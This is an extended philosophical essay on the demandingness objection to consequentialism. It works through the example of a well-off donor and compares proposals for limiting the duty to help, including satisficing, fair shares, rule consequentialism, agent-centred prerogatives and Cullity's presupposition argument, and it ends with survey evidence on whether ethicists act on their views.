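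The example doesn't fit the demandingness objection well. Williams's George has been struggling to find work and has a family to support, so the job would leave him better off, at least financially. As Thomas Hurka points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George also thinks that accepting would be wrong, not merely that he may refuse. That is a complaint about which acts utilitarianism permits and requires, not about how much people must sacrifice. Hurka adds that the simplest cases of excessive demands don't threaten anyone's identity. A theory can seem too demanding merely because it forbids a person to relax for an evening.

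Tanyi argues, conversely, that a theory could ask very little of people and still violate their integrity if it ignored how they relate to their own deepest commitments. So the integrity objection may be sound, but it isn't really about how much a theory demands.

The force of Williams's appeal to integrity also depends on what the person's projects are. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), observes that Williams persuades us only while we think of projects that lead people to neglect others. If a man has built his life around a business that runs on forced labour, we don't think his integrity gives him any claim to continue it. So Williams needs to distinguish harming people from failing to help them before his argument can protect the right projects.

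Susan Wolf's article *Moral Saints* (1982) describes the damage in more ordinary terms. A moral saint is someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all their time raising money for famine relief has no time to read novels or learn the oboe, and Wolf thought such a person would be dull company and not an ideal to aim at. Her criticism seems to apply to the donor, who may see her friends only as often as it takes to keep her giving.

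But Wolf thought that moral goodness is one kind of excellence among several, and that a person can have good reason not to be as moral as possible. She didn't conclude that we should make our moral theories less demanding. If she was right, her saints are evidence about how much weight to give morality in our lives, rather than evidence that morality requires less.

### Whose costs count?

Sobel's 2007 paper contains the most damaging reply to the objection. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialism requires Joe to give her a kidney. The critic says that this is too great a loss for Joe. But if morality lets Joe refuse, Sally loses her life, which is a greater loss than a kidney. If we object to a theory because of how much people lose under it, Sally has a stronger objection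 to the critic's theory than Joe has to consequentialism.

Critics find this reply perverse, and Sobel asks why. The obvious answer is that consequentialism *requires* Joe to bear his loss, whereas the rival theory merely *permits* Sally's to happen. But consequentialists do not accept that this difference matters, so anyone who thinks it does has already rejected consequentialism, before considering how demanding it is. The objection therefore assumes that consequentialism is false, which is what it was meant to prove.

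Sobel then considers other versions of the objection and finds that none avoids the problem. One version looks at the total burden of obeying a theory over a lifetime, which is certainly far greater for consequentialism than for commonsense morality. But this total leaves out everything that people lose because nobody helps them. Another version says that consequentialism never lets up, and would be bearable if it allowed occasional breaks, but the poor get no breaks from poverty either. A third says that the largest burden on any single person should be as small as possible. Some philosophers defend this principle for other reasons, but it favours Sally. Finally, one could define a "demand" as something a theory requires. Sobel says we can use the word like that, but we then need some reason to care more about demands than about other burdens. He compares a person who counts only the taxes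 he pays and ignores what he gets in return.

MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell go further in *The Demandingness Objection*. They suggest that non-utilitarian theories are the ones that demand too much, because they impose greater burdens overall and concentrate them on the people least able to bear them.

Hurka answers Sobel in the Stanford entry. He says that a duty applies to a particular person and is demanding if that person loses a lot by fulfilling it. Joe has the duty, so only Joe's losses bear on whether it is too demanding. Hurka also denies that the objection rests on the distinction between doing and allowing. Someone who can survive only by killing an innocent person has an extremely demanding duty to let himself die, although this duty requires him to allow his death, not to cause it. Consequentialism also faces two separate objections, that it permits too much and that it demands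 too much. They are separate because W. D. Ross's theory, with its independent duties not to kill or lie, escapes the first but not the second.

I think Hurka is right that these are different objections, but the distinction doesn't answer Sobel's challenge to the one about demands. Hurka explains which costs make a duty demanding. Sobel asks why those costs should limit the duty when Sally's are greater, and a definition can't settle that. Hurka himself says that counting the costs to the people left without help would lead to something like impartial consequentialism. So a critic needs a positive reason to let Joe give his own good extra weight.

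A critic could reply that the difference between requiring and permitting is one of Hooker's credible convictions. On this view, people have a stronger claim to keep their own kidneys than to receive other people's, and this needs no further justification. The position is respectable, but it is no longer an objection to how much a theory demands. Commonsense morality can be just as demanding, since it forbids Sally to kidnap Joe and take his kidney even though she will die without it, and hardly anyone calls that too demanding.

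York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, uses a different example to argue that there is no fixed limit on how much morality can require a person to sacrifice. Villagers agree to take turns keeping watch at night. If attackers come, the guard must blow a horn, which will draw the attackers towards her. When they come one night, the guard clearly has to blow the horn, though she may die. York then imagines that attacks happen every few nights, because a defender of the limit might reply that the rule carries little risk overall when attacks are rare. The agreement still makes everyone safer, each guard has been protected while others kept watch, and she must still blow the horn.

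York concludes that a theory isn't too demanding merely because the sacrifices it requires pass some threshold, but it can be if they are too great *for the reasons it gives*. For example, it might require a man to give his eyes to somebody who would get slightly more use out of them, or to die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte. Tanyi cites a similar complaint by Douglas Portmore, that utilitarianism would have people sacrifice their own lives, and those of the people they love most, for the smallest possible net gain in well-being. Such complaints avoid part of Sobel's argument because they don't depend only on the size of the sacrifice. But anyone who makes them must still explain why a person's own eyes should count for more with him than they would with a stranger.

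### Can it be reasonable to refuse?

Tanyi distinguishes two meanings of "too demanding". A theory may require sacrifices that morality does not in fact require, or it may require sacrifices that people have no decisive reason to make, whether or not morality requires them.

Paul Hurley pressed the second possibility in a 2006 article on whether consequentialism makes too many demands or none at all. A standard can classify acts as right and wrong without giving anyone a reason to care. A club's rules classify some ways of dressing as wrong, but they demand nothing of a person who has no reason to follow them. Hurley thinks that a moral theory demands only the sacrifices that people have reason to make. Consequentialists have said a lot about which acts are right, but much less about why a person should do them. If the donor agrees that it is wrong to keep her $70,000 but has no decisive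 reason to avoid this kind of wrongdoing, then consequentialism isn't too demanding for her and may demand nothing of her at all.

Sobel thinks this is overstated. We can sensibly ask how much we would have to give up to live up to a standard before deciding whether anyone has reason to. And consequentialists may only be trying to work out what morality requires, which would still be useful to people who want to be moral.

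But Hurley's question suggests where the feeling of excessive demand may come from. Most people assume that if morality requires something, they have most reason to do it. It seems to the donor that she has very good reasons not to give up her home, her friends and her plans, so she infers that morality can't require her to. She could equally well drop the assumption and say that morality does require the sacrifice, but that she has stronger reasons of other kinds not to make it. Sobel considers this a serious possibility, and it fits what Wolf says about saints.

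The drawback of this view is that "That would be wrong" often won't settle what to do, as it normally does. A bully could say the same thing as the donor. Those who are unwilling to weaken morality in this way can still object that consequentialism tells people to do what they lack decisive reason to do. Whether this objection succeeds depends on a general theory of reasons, and Sobel doubts that any popular theory would count against consequentialism without also counting against the milder alternatives that critics prefer.

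### "Ought" and "can"

The remaining reason to accept the second premise is that people can't sacrifice so much. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If people can't live as Singer's strong principle requires, they have no duty to.

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, shows that "can" has many meanings. Nobody can find a married bachelor, because the idea contradicts itself, or run a mile in two minutes, because human bodies don't go that fast. Almost nobody can memorise a string of five hundred digits, and most people could not strangle a baby, though their hands are strong enough. We could almost certainly do much of what we call impossible if it mattered enough to us. Lichtenberg says she couldn't run a mile in eight minutes, for example, but she has never trained for it and almost certainly could if it became important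 to her.

Neither of the first two kinds of obstacle prevents the donor from giving her $70,000. She could transfer it in a few minutes, so if she "can't" give it, that is because she can't bring herself to.

The political philosopher David Estlund distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to bring oneself to do it, and argues that only the former removes a duty. One test of ability is whether a person would succeed if they tried and didn't give up. Someone who can't swim would fail to reach a drowning child however hard he tried. A man who can't bring himself to repay a loan, because he likes having the money, would succeed at once if he tried. Nobody thinks his fondness for money cancels the debt. If it did, people could escape their duties by being selfish enough.

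Some cases are harder to classify. A person with a severe phobia may try as hard as anyone could and still freeze, and it would be harsh to say that she was able to go on. Perhaps a few people react similarly to giving away money. Someone may also be able to make any one large gift but unable to keep making them for forty years without breaking down. These limits are real, but they would excuse only particular people at particular times, and most well-off people would still have a duty to give far more than they do.

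In *The Moral Gap*, the philosopher John Hare takes "can" more strictly. According to Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 4 of John Hare's The Moral Gap*, he follows Kant in holding that I must be able to want to do my duty, not just able to do it if I wanted to. On this view, human motivation affects what morality can require, so a defender of impartial morality has to show that people could come to want to do what it requires.

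In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan argues that impartial morality draws on motivation people already have, and that a defect in how they grasp the facts keeps them from acting on it. He starts from prudence. People care too little about pain in the distant future, but nobody concludes that they have no reason to avoid it. Their belief in the future pain is merely pale, and it would move them if it were as vivid as their belief in a present pain. Kagan thinks the same is true of other people's pain. Everyone knows that children are dying of malaria, but only in the pale way that a young smoker knows about lung cancer. If all our beliefs were vivid, including those about other people's interests, we would tend to act as impartial morality requires.

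Hare thinks this exaggerates human powers. "Vivid" could mean that we see another person's situation clearly, or that we care about it, and clarity doesn't guarantee caring. Family members often know exactly what each other needs and still act out of envy or resentment. Some people enjoy causing distress, and a torturer, one might add, needs a vivid idea of what his victim feels. Hare grants that vividness often makes people somewhat less selfish, as when they become close to someone or imagine their plight in detail. But Kagan needs it to make everyone's concern for others stronger than their self-interest. People also choose not to know too much about famine, or persuade themselves that some respectable principle permits what suits them. Hare compares aiming at complete impartiality by our own efforts to trying to jump to the moon. As a Christian, he thinks people can meet the standard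 with the help of God's grace, so he doesn't conclude that we should lower it.

Hare's criticism of Kagan is convincing as psychology. We don't know what a person would do if all their beliefs were equally vivid, and the evidence from families gives little support for Kagan's optimism. But Kagan needs his claim about vivid beliefs only if duties depend on what people could come to want. If Estlund is right that they don't, the duty still holds, even though Kagan is too optimistic about how people would act.

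Some evidence also suggests that human motivation is more flexible than Hare's comparison implies. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, points out that Buddhist teachers bring up novices to believe that there is no lasting self, a belief that may support a more impartial ethics. Societies have also taught their members to carry out human sacrifices and suicide attacks. People can evidently learn to act against their own interests, at least if they start young. These examples don't establish that people can learn to care equally about everyone, and several required hatred of outsiders.

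### Should morality fit what people are like?

Robert Goodin, a utilitarian political philosopher, thinks it is backwards to let people's ordinary capacities set the limits of duty. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that, on this approach, "bad behaviour, if sufficiently common, is self-excusing". He argues that morality exists to guide conduct, so we should fit our conduct to its demands, and people who find they can't give enough are at fault.

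Lichtenberg shares his worry about a race to the bottom, in which people search psychology journals for findings that excuse them. But she rejects his conclusion. She argues that if morality is to guide action, it has to guide human beings, and that it is unreasonable to press them too far beyond their natural capacities and inclinations. The line between what is impossible and what is very hard isn't sharp, so she thinks a practical morality has to take account of both.

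She also thinks philosophers have been too quick to translate "ought" into "duty". When she asks her students about the child in the pond, they say that of course one ought to save him, and that it would be wrong not to. But they often hesitate when she asks whether one has a moral *obligation* to save him. Perhaps some think the state may enforce an obligation. Others may fear that admitting one here will force them to admit many more.

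If a philosopher announces that every American family of four with an income between $100,000 and $300,000 has a duty to give away 10 per cent, a few listeners might agree and start giving, though Lichtenberg says this hardly ever happens. Some will agree but change nothing, and most will ask why they should accept a theory with such strange results. Lichtenberg thinks this is a reasonable question, because no moral theory is credible enough to yield a precise percentage. She thinks it would be better to say that severe poverty ought not to exist, and then look for ways to reduce it that people will find easy.

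She thinks it is wrong not to relieve another person's suffering when one can do so without significant sacrifice, and she takes this to be more certain than any theory. She suggests that people with incomes above $100,000 have a duty to give at least a few per cent, which is modest but still more than the 1.7 per cent that Americans give on average.

Goodin and Lichtenberg disagree less than it seems, because several of Lichtenberg's arguments are about what to say to people and whom to blame. She is surely right that psychology matters there, since a demand that makes everyone defensive saves nobody. But her own discussion of slavery suggests that psychology doesn't determine what is right. She says that slavery was a terrible wrong, and also that whether we should blame a particular slaveholder depends on whether he had a reasonable opportunity to know and do better. The number of slaveholders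 who could bring themselves to free their slaves affects whether we should blame one of them, but not whether slavery was wrong. It is hard to see why reluctance should make failing to help permissible if it didn't make slaveholding permissible.

Lichtenberg also insists that human capacities can change. People once thought nobody could run a mile in four minutes. Changing capacities are a problem for anyone who relies on human limits to keep morality undemanding. If people owe little because they can't bring themselves to give more, they will owe more once giving becomes easier.

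### Which versions survive?

The motivational version fails as a general defence of the well off, because most of them could give much more if they tried. The claim that some sacrifices are too great for any moral theory to require also fails, because almost everyone accepts a duty to die rather than kill an innocent person. Williams may have found a real fault in utilitarianism, but the fault isn't that it demands too much.

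Two versions of the objection remain. In the first, critics treat the intuition about Affluent as evidence against consequentialism without claiming to explain it. In the second, they argue that the sacrifice can be out of proportion to the reasons for making it. The strength of this argument depends on how much the donor has already given. It's hard to call her first dollar a disproportionate sacrifice, since it does a hundred times as much good for the stranger as for her. The argument is strongest for the last dollar she gives before she is as poor as the stranger, because that dollar does hardly any more good than harm. So the objection is stronger against Singer's strong principle than against his moderate one, and it does little to defend people who give only 1 per cent. To establish where between the first dollar and the last she may stop, critics still need a principle that explains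 why, and by how much, she may favour herself.

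## Can the duty to help be limited on principle?

Philosophers have looked for a principled limit on the duty to help in two ways. Some consequentialists argue that counting everyone's good equally, if people do it sensibly, requires the donor to give less than $70,000 a year. Others think the theory needs changing, for example by letting her count her own good for more than a stranger's.

### Limits that come from the consequences

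Sidgwick argued that people usually do the most good by helping themselves, their families and their friends, whose needs they understand much better than those of distant strangers. On this view, the donor should spend her money where she best understands its effects. This is partly right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can seriously doubt that $1,000 does more for people it saves from starvation than for a well-off family. Even if the donor's ignorance wasted nine-tenths of her gift, the rest would do the stranger ten times as much good as keeping all of it would do her. She can also reduce the problem by sending cash, since the recipients know what they need.

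A better argument starts from the donor's weaknesses. Two-level consequentialists, such as the British philosopher R. M. Hare, separate what makes an act right from the best way of deciding what to do. The right act is still the one with the best outcome. But people who try to work out the best outcome every time will often get it wrong, so they should mostly follow simple rules that lead them to do the most good over the years. A rule is no use to the donor if she can't keep to it. If she gives $70,000 a year, burns out after five years and never gives again, she gives $350,000 in total. If she gives $25,000 a year for forty years, she gives $1 million, so she should adopt the easier rule.

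Mulgan objects that the best rule for her may still be far more demanding than critics will accept, especially while few other people give. If she could keep giving $40,000 a year, $25,000 is too little. Whichever rule she follows, the theory still implies that she acts wrongly, judged by the facts, whenever she could have done more good. Richard Arneson replies that people who follow the best rule for them aren't to blame for such acts, but critics want more than an excuse for them, as with Affluent's music lessons.

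Peter Railton used similar reasoning to defend friendships and personal projects. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he asked whether consequentialism defeats itself by estranging people from the things they care about. His answer relies on what he calls the sophisticated consequentialist. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes this person as committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life, but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Suppose the donor flies out to see her sick sister simply because she loves her. The fare would have done more good if spent on malaria nets. But someone who weighed every visit against malaria nets might have no close relationships, and might do less good over her lifetime. A consequentialist can therefore want the donor to be someone who buys the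 ticket without making that comparison.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton misidentifies the problem. What kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions under which they would end it, and the sophisticated consequentialist is disposed to end any relationship that stops being for the best. One could reply that most friendships have moral conditions, since a decent person would break with a friend who asked for help covering up a murder. But such situations rarely arise, whereas the donor's friendships would be at risk whenever she could do slightly more good without them.

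Even if Railton's defence of friendship succeeds, it lets the donor keep only a little more of her money, because she can have friends without taking expensive holidays with them.

The arguments from burnout and lasting commitments depend on facts about human motivation. Suppose the donor has a twin with the same salary and more stamina, who could live on $30,000 for forty years without resenting it. By their reasoning, the twin has to give $70,000 a year, while the donor may stop at $25,000. If the donor toughened up, or came to enjoy giving, she would have to give more too. But people who think she is entitled to keep some of her money don't usually think the entitlement depends on her weakness.

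### Doing enough good

Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that consequentialists should stop requiring the best outcome and count an act as right if its outcome is good enough, a view philosophers call satisficing. "Good enough" could mean that everyone has a reasonably good life, but the world is so far from that standard that the donor would have to give just as much. It could instead mean that she has achieved a reasonable share of the improvement she could make. If that share is two-thirds, and the most she can give is $70,000, she must give about $46,700.

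A limit on how much good a person must do takes no account of how much she would have to sacrifice to do it. It might not require her to give her life to save six people, but it might require her to give it to save four of them. It also excuses her from helping even when she would sacrifice nothing. Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* retells Mulgan's story of Achilles, who can magically lift any number of people out of poverty and deliberately picks a number that leaves some of them poor.

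Ben Bradley found worse cases for satisficing, in which someone intervenes to prevent a better outcome that would otherwise have happened. Suppose a dead man's estate is about to send $70,000 to a malaria charity, and someone can cancel a third of the payment for no benefit to anyone. Satisficing permits this because the remaining two-thirds is good enough.

Defenders reply that an outcome isn't good enough if a better one was available at no extra burden to the agent. Chappell builds this into his own version, which limits the effort people must make and requires them to do as much good as they can within that limit. This deals with Achilles and with Bradley's cases, but it makes the limit depend on the burden to the agent instead of the amount of good done.

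Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that a fixed limit on burdens also fails. It requires too much when a small burden would achieve almost nothing. For instance, a man with a spare bouquet would have to go out in bad weather to give it to a neighbour who would enjoy it only a little. A fixed limit requires too little when the stakes are very high. In Weber's other example, a man stuck on a railway track can save himself only by blowing up a full express train. He must not blow it up, even though letting the train hit him is as heavy a burden as there could be.

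Weber therefore compares the two quantities directly. Suppose act *a* has a better outcome than act *b* but is more burdensome. The test is the ratio:

(good done by *a* − good done by *b*) ÷ (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

If this ratio is high enough, *b* is wrong, but Weber doesn't say how high it must be. When two acts are equally burdensome, the one with the better outcome is always required.

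Weber tests the proposal on repeated gifts, using an example from Ulla Wessels in which every €50 saves a life. If the first €50 is worth giving, the same ratio of money to lives saved seems to require giving another €50, and then another, until the money runs out. Wessels would give people a "bulk discount", so that the more they have already sacrificed, the more good a further sacrifice must do to be required. Weber thinks this is unnecessary because money matters more to people as they have less of it, so each gift reduces the giver's well-being more than the one before.

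That is true, but it hardly helps the donor. On the logarithmic scale, a $5,500 gift that takes her from $35,500 to $30,000 reduces her well-being only about three times as much as one that takes her from $100,000 to $94,500. If the ratio for her first gift is more than three times what Weber's test requires, all the others pass too. The rule would let her stop partway only if Weber set the required ratio within that narrow range.

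### A fair share

Liam Murphy's rule is that each person must do only as much as they would have to do if everyone did their part. Suppose the goal is to send $1,000 this year to each of the 18.6 million very poor households in GiveDirectly's five countries, and that ten million people as rich as the donor should share the cost equally. The total is $18.6 billion, so her share is $1,860. Under Murphy's rule, she owes that amount even if nobody else pays.

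Murphy holds that each person owes only what they would have to give if everyone did their share, because a duty should not become heavier merely because other people neglect theirs. He therefore avoids the mistake that Singer found in the argument for a £5 limit.

The Stanford entry gives a simple counterexample. Two people could save a third by paying $10 each, but one refuses. Murphy's rule doesn't require the other to pay the extra $10, although the third person will die without it. The victim still needs $20 from whoever will pay it, and has done nothing to lose the claim to be saved, even if, as a defender could say, the victim's complaint is against the person who refused. The willing rescuer also has a good complaint against that person, but it's hard to see how the unfairness gives her a reason to let somebody die.

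Murphy's rule also sets no limit when nobody else can help. If only the donor can save two drowning people, her fair share is the whole rescue, even though she would die saving them. Murphy could accept this criticism, since he aimed to divide the work of helping fairly, not to keep anyone's sacrifice small.

### The best rules for everyone to accept

Rule consequentialists judge acts by general rules, and judge the rules by their consequences. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose acceptance by about 90 per cent of people would have the best results. Those results include the burden of getting people to accept the code, and Hooker assumes ordinary people with the usual attachments to themselves and their families. Getting them all to accept a very demanding code would take so much effort that a milder one would do more good overall. Unlike the two-level view,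 Hooker's view makes the milder code the standard of what is right, so the donor who follows it does nothing wrong.

If nine million of the ten million rich people paid for the cash transfers, each would owe about $2,070. But most of them don't pay, so Hooker adds a duty to prevent disasters, which can require more of those who do. To limit this duty, he adds up the costs over a person's life: "The cost to the agents is to be assessed aggregatively, not iteratively." The donor can't treat each $5,500 as a separate small sacrifice, and nobody else can ask her to. Once her gifts over the years amount to a significant cost, she may stop. Hooker leaves it to judgment how much is significant.

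Mulgan, who raised the demandingness objection against other consequentialists, has his own version of consequentialism. He asks which moral outlook it would be best to teach the next generation. The difficulty of changing adults' minds then doesn't count, but there are still limits to what children can learn.

Milder rules may not do more good, even if people obey them more often. A donor who obeys a rule to give $10,000 a year in eight years out of ten gives an average of $8,000 a year. If the rule were $50,000 and she obeyed it in only three years out of ten, she would average $15,000.

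Sauchelli doubts that the difficulty of teaching people the rules and getting them to accept them will keep the rules mild, since societies have taught people to believe and do very demanding things. Mulgan also wants his outlook to be justifiable to people in a "broken future", where climate change, for example, has made food and water scarce. They would hardly accept that their ancestors needed so many luxuries.

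Sauchelli's more basic criticism is of how Mulgan's theory explains such permissions. Suppose the best code lets a man spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass instead of helping his neighbours. According to Mulgan's theory, he may do so because teaching people a stricter code would be too great a burden. But that seems irrelevant to why he may. Similarly, if the donor may keep $60,000, one would expect the reason to be about her and the people she could help, not about the difficulty of moral education.

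Sauchelli considers repairing the theory by counting only the difficulties that come from human nature, such as people's attachment to their children. But some people are also naturally aggressive, and nobody thinks the moral code should be easier on them for that reason. The theory would then need a further principle to determine which parts of human nature deserve allowance, and that principle, not the difficulty of teaching the code, would explain why the donor may keep her money. Sauchelli doesn't regard a demanding result as a serious fault, and thinks people should favour their own generation less than they do.

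### Better and worse, without right and wrong

Alastair Norcross would drop the requirement to help altogether. His scalar consequentialism ranks acts from better to worse without dividing them into right and wrong. For the donor, giving $70,000 is better than giving $10,000, which is better than giving $1,000, but none of these is a duty, so the theory can't require too much.

Norcross argues that the line between right and wrong serves no useful purpose. Suppose people must give 10 per cent of their income. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones, who earns the same, between 11 and 12. Persuading either of them to give the extra 1 per cent would do equal good, even though only Smith would move from acting wrongly to acting rightly.

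In *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, Kagan (2025) accepts that a third person has no more reason to persuade Smith than Jones. But he thinks the line between right and wrong matters to Smith, because Smith can learn from it whether he is making a moral mistake. From a ranking, the donor can learn that giving $70,000 is better than giving $10,000, but not whether giving $10,000 is acceptable. Norcross allows people to call acts right or wrong by comparison with an alternative that the conversation makes relevant. Among colleagues who give 1 per cent, the donor's $10,000 would be right, and among people who give half their income it might be wrong. Kagan notes that in some conversations this standard would be just as demanding as ordinary consequentialism.

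Abolishing duties may not make morality any easier to live with. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, takes a view close to Hurley's, that a theory is demanding in the troubling sense if it implies that people have most reason to make large sacrifices, whatever terms it is stated in. Norcross explains why people shouldn't commit murder by saying that they have as much reason to avoid a very bad act as they would if it were wrong. The same must then hold for keeping money that could save lives, so people have as much reason to donate it on Norcross's view as they would if donating were a duty.

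One could reply that duties bring guilt and blame, and that the donor is better off without them. Case answers that this reply also assumes that guilt is the fitting response to wrongdoing but not to merely inferior acts, and that this difference affects how demanding a theory is. Both assumptions are reasonable, and a donor who suffers mainly from guilt may find Norcross's view a relief. But if her complaint is that she has most reason to live on $30,000 a year, Norcross has not answered it.

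### Counting your own good for more

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed a prerogative that addresses the cost to the agent directly. He lets people give their own interests a certain amount of extra weight. Kagan complains that Scheffler's statement of the rule is garbled, but the idea is clear enough. Let C be what an act would cost the donor, B the benefit to everybody else, and M the factor by which she may multiply her own loss. The net good forgone if she refuses is B − C, and she may refuse if:

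M × C ≥ B − C

She may also make the sacrifice, so the rule allows generosity beyond duty. If M is 0, the rule is ordinary consequentialism.

Suppose the donor gives to the charity that does three times as much good as cash. If M is 10, she may stop once another dollar would do others no more than eleven times as much good as it would do her. She reaches that point when she has $3,667 left, which is far less than she needs to keep her job, so she still gives $70,000. If M is 100, she may stop when she has $33,667 left, which means giving $66,333. She may give nothing only if M is at least 299.

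Scheffler defends the prerogative on the grounds that people naturally care about their own lives and projects out of proportion to their weight from an impartial standpoint, and that morality should reflect this. Kagan replies that people's tendency to favour themselves is no reason to permit it, and that the same reasoning would lead to egoism. Fiona Woollard suggests that our bodies, time and money would not really belong to us if we had to hand them over whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. Woollard's argument is more convincing, but it supports only a small M. It doesn't explain why the donor may keep a dollar that would do someone else three hundred times as much good.

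A large M also leads to Kagan's most serious objection. The formula compares the sizes of gains and losses, and does not distinguish between causing a loss and allowing one. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If M is large enough to permit that refusal, it also permits a man to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

The obvious reply is to add a rule against harming people, which Scheffler did not want to do. Kagan then asks why what the agent would lose should count against a duty to help but not against a duty not to kill. The answer could be, as the Stanford entry describes, that it counts against both but the duty not to kill is much stronger. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and a person may count their own life as ten lives. Then nobody may kill just to survive, let alone for an inheritance.

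This answer relies on the act-omission doctrine, which Persson and Savulescu reject, so they can't use it to defend a generous prerogative. They would have to make M so small that the donor must pay to save the stranger.

Chappell's version of satisficing faces the same problem, which he tries to solve without the doctrine. He treats an act as a breach of duty when it shows too little concern for others. Killing usually shows less concern than failing to help, because a killer is normally vividly aware of his victim, while we mostly don't think about the people we fail to help. This works for the rich uncle, but less well for a factory owner who dumps poison in a river and never thinks about the people who drink from it downstream.

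Theron Pummer makes past sacrifices count by letting M, the weight the donor may give her own losses, grow with her total sacrifice. With a fixed M, her hundredth gift would count the same as her first. A cap on lifetime sacrifice would let her stop giving, but once she had reached it she could refuse to spend $1 to save a drowning child.

Suppose, for illustration, that M starts at 10 and doubles each time the donor's lifetime gifts pass another $100,000. She would have to give $70,000 a year for nearly six years, until M reached 160. She could then keep $53,667 a year. After about eight years she would have given $500,000, enough to save 90 to 140 lives. M would rise to 320, and she could stop giving. She would still have to wade into Singer's pond, because dirty clothes are a tiny loss compared with a child's life.

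The rule also gives someone who has wrongly kept nearly everything for thirty years less claim to refuse now, which may be why many people feel they ought to "give back" when they retire. It is still hard to say how fast M should grow. But Pummer's proposal fits the common judgments that people who have done nothing must do a lot and that those who have done a great deal may rest, which a fixed prerogative can't combine.

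### Why save a life if nobody may enjoy one?

Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, tries to derive the limit from the duty to help itself. He points out that a prerogative doesn't solve the problem of repeated demands unless it is so strong that it excuses people even from the easiest rescues. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's interests in friendship, achievement and enjoyment can require us to help them, and these goods are much of the reason why saving a life benefits the person saved.
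2. An interest can't require us to help if it is an interest in something that would be wrong for the person to have or do. If a man would be more comfortable breaking a serious promise, his comfort does not oblige anyone to help him break it.
3. So it must be permissible for other people to pursue friendship, achievement and enjoyment.
4. If it is permissible for them, it is permissible for us.

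We therefore can't start from the duty to save lives and conclude that nobody may spend money on the things that make life worth living. Like Hooker, Cullity considers the total sacrifice that helping requires. A donor may refuse when that sacrifice is so large that other people could have a duty to help her avoid it. She can keep her friendships and perhaps her piano, but it's much less likely that anyone could have a duty to help her avoid driving an old car.

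Arneson replies that Cullity confuses what is right with what is good. If the donor gives away $1,000, the recipients may spend some of it on pleasures. Even if that were wrong of them, the pleasure would still be good for them. Because they are much poorer, they would also benefit more from the money than she would, so giving it away would do more good than keeping it.

This reply works for a consequentialist, who thinks that benefits count even when people obtain them wrongly. But Cullity's second premise is that such benefits cannot create a duty to help, and the example of the promise gives it some support.

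His fourth premise is more doubtful. Unlike a woman living on $1,000 a year who spends some of it on her daughter's wedding, the donor who spends money this way gives up a chance to do somebody else a hundred times as much good. That difference could make the same kind of spending permissible for her and wrong for the donor.

Cullity answers that we also recognise duties to help people who are well off. If the donor could easily pass on a message that would reunite a rich man with a dear friend, it would be wrong not to. By Cullity's reasoning, this duty presupposes that rich people are permitted to pursue their friendships. A determined consequentialist can reply that the duty exists only if helping the rich man does the most good. Cullity admits that his argument can't rule out this reply, since it shows only what our ordinary judgments about helping commit us to. But Singer's readers usually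 accept those judgments, and Singer's own argument began with one of them.

### Which limits reduce the demand?

| Proposal | What the donor must give |
|---|---|
| Two-level rule | As much as she can keep up, $25,000 a year in the example |
| Satisficing at two-thirds | $46,700 a year |
| Fair share, with ten million donors | $1,860 for the year's cash transfers |
| Hooker's rules | About $2,070 for the same transfers, and more to prevent disaster until her total sacrifice is significant |
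| Scalar consequentialism | Nothing, though giving $70,000 a year is still best |
| Prerogative, M = 10 | $70,000 a year |
| Prerogative, M = 100 | $66,333 a year |
| Prerogative that grows with past sacrifice | $500,000 in total, over about eight years |
| Cullity's limit | Whatever she can give without a substantial loss to her life as a whole |

Of the rules that keep a duty to give, Murphy's saves the donor the most money, but it leaves the people whom other donors have abandoned with less help. Scalar consequentialism places the demand in her reasons for giving instead of in a duty to give. Chappell deliberately does something similar. He would say that she has most reason to give whatever does the most good but a duty only to make a decent effort, and that giving more is always better between those two levels. This gives her a good defence against blame, but no reason to think that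 keeping the money is as good a choice as giving it away. The two-level rule lowers her target only while she is too weak to do more.

Hooker, Pummer and Cullity offer the donor more relief, because they count her sacrifices over her whole life and let her stop while there are still people she could save. None of them gives an exact stopping point, and Hooker's depends partly on how hard it is to get people to accept stricter rules. But all three would still consider the usual 1 or 2 per cent too little. On the logarithmic scale, giving $10,000 a year reduces the donor's well-being no more than losing $100 a year would reduce the stranger's.

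## Why do people give less than demanding morality asks?

Some well-off people give only 1 or 2 per cent of their income because they reject demanding moral views. Like the dentist who lives up to commonsense morality, they have no motivation gap. Others accept that they ought to give much more but don't.

### People who disagree and people who don't act

It is hard to say how common each group is. Some of the best evidence comes from professional ethicists. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, reports a questionnaire that he and Joshua Rust sent to professors in five American states in 2009. Among ethicists, 60 per cent rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. But when the questionnaire later asked whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal,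 about 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had, compared with 38 per cent of the whole sample. Ethicists also held stricter views about giving to charity, and again the researchers detected no matching difference in behaviour.

These figures don't show how many people acted against their own convictions. Forty per cent of the ethicists did not think eating meat was bad, and they could account for all of the 37 per cent who had just eaten it. But ethicists were three times as likely as non-philosophers to think eating meat was bad, and about as likely to eat it, which would be a strange coincidence if the view usually changed people's diets. So many people who accept a demanding view probably fail to act on it. Four in five non-philosophers, however, did not think eating meat was bad in the first place.

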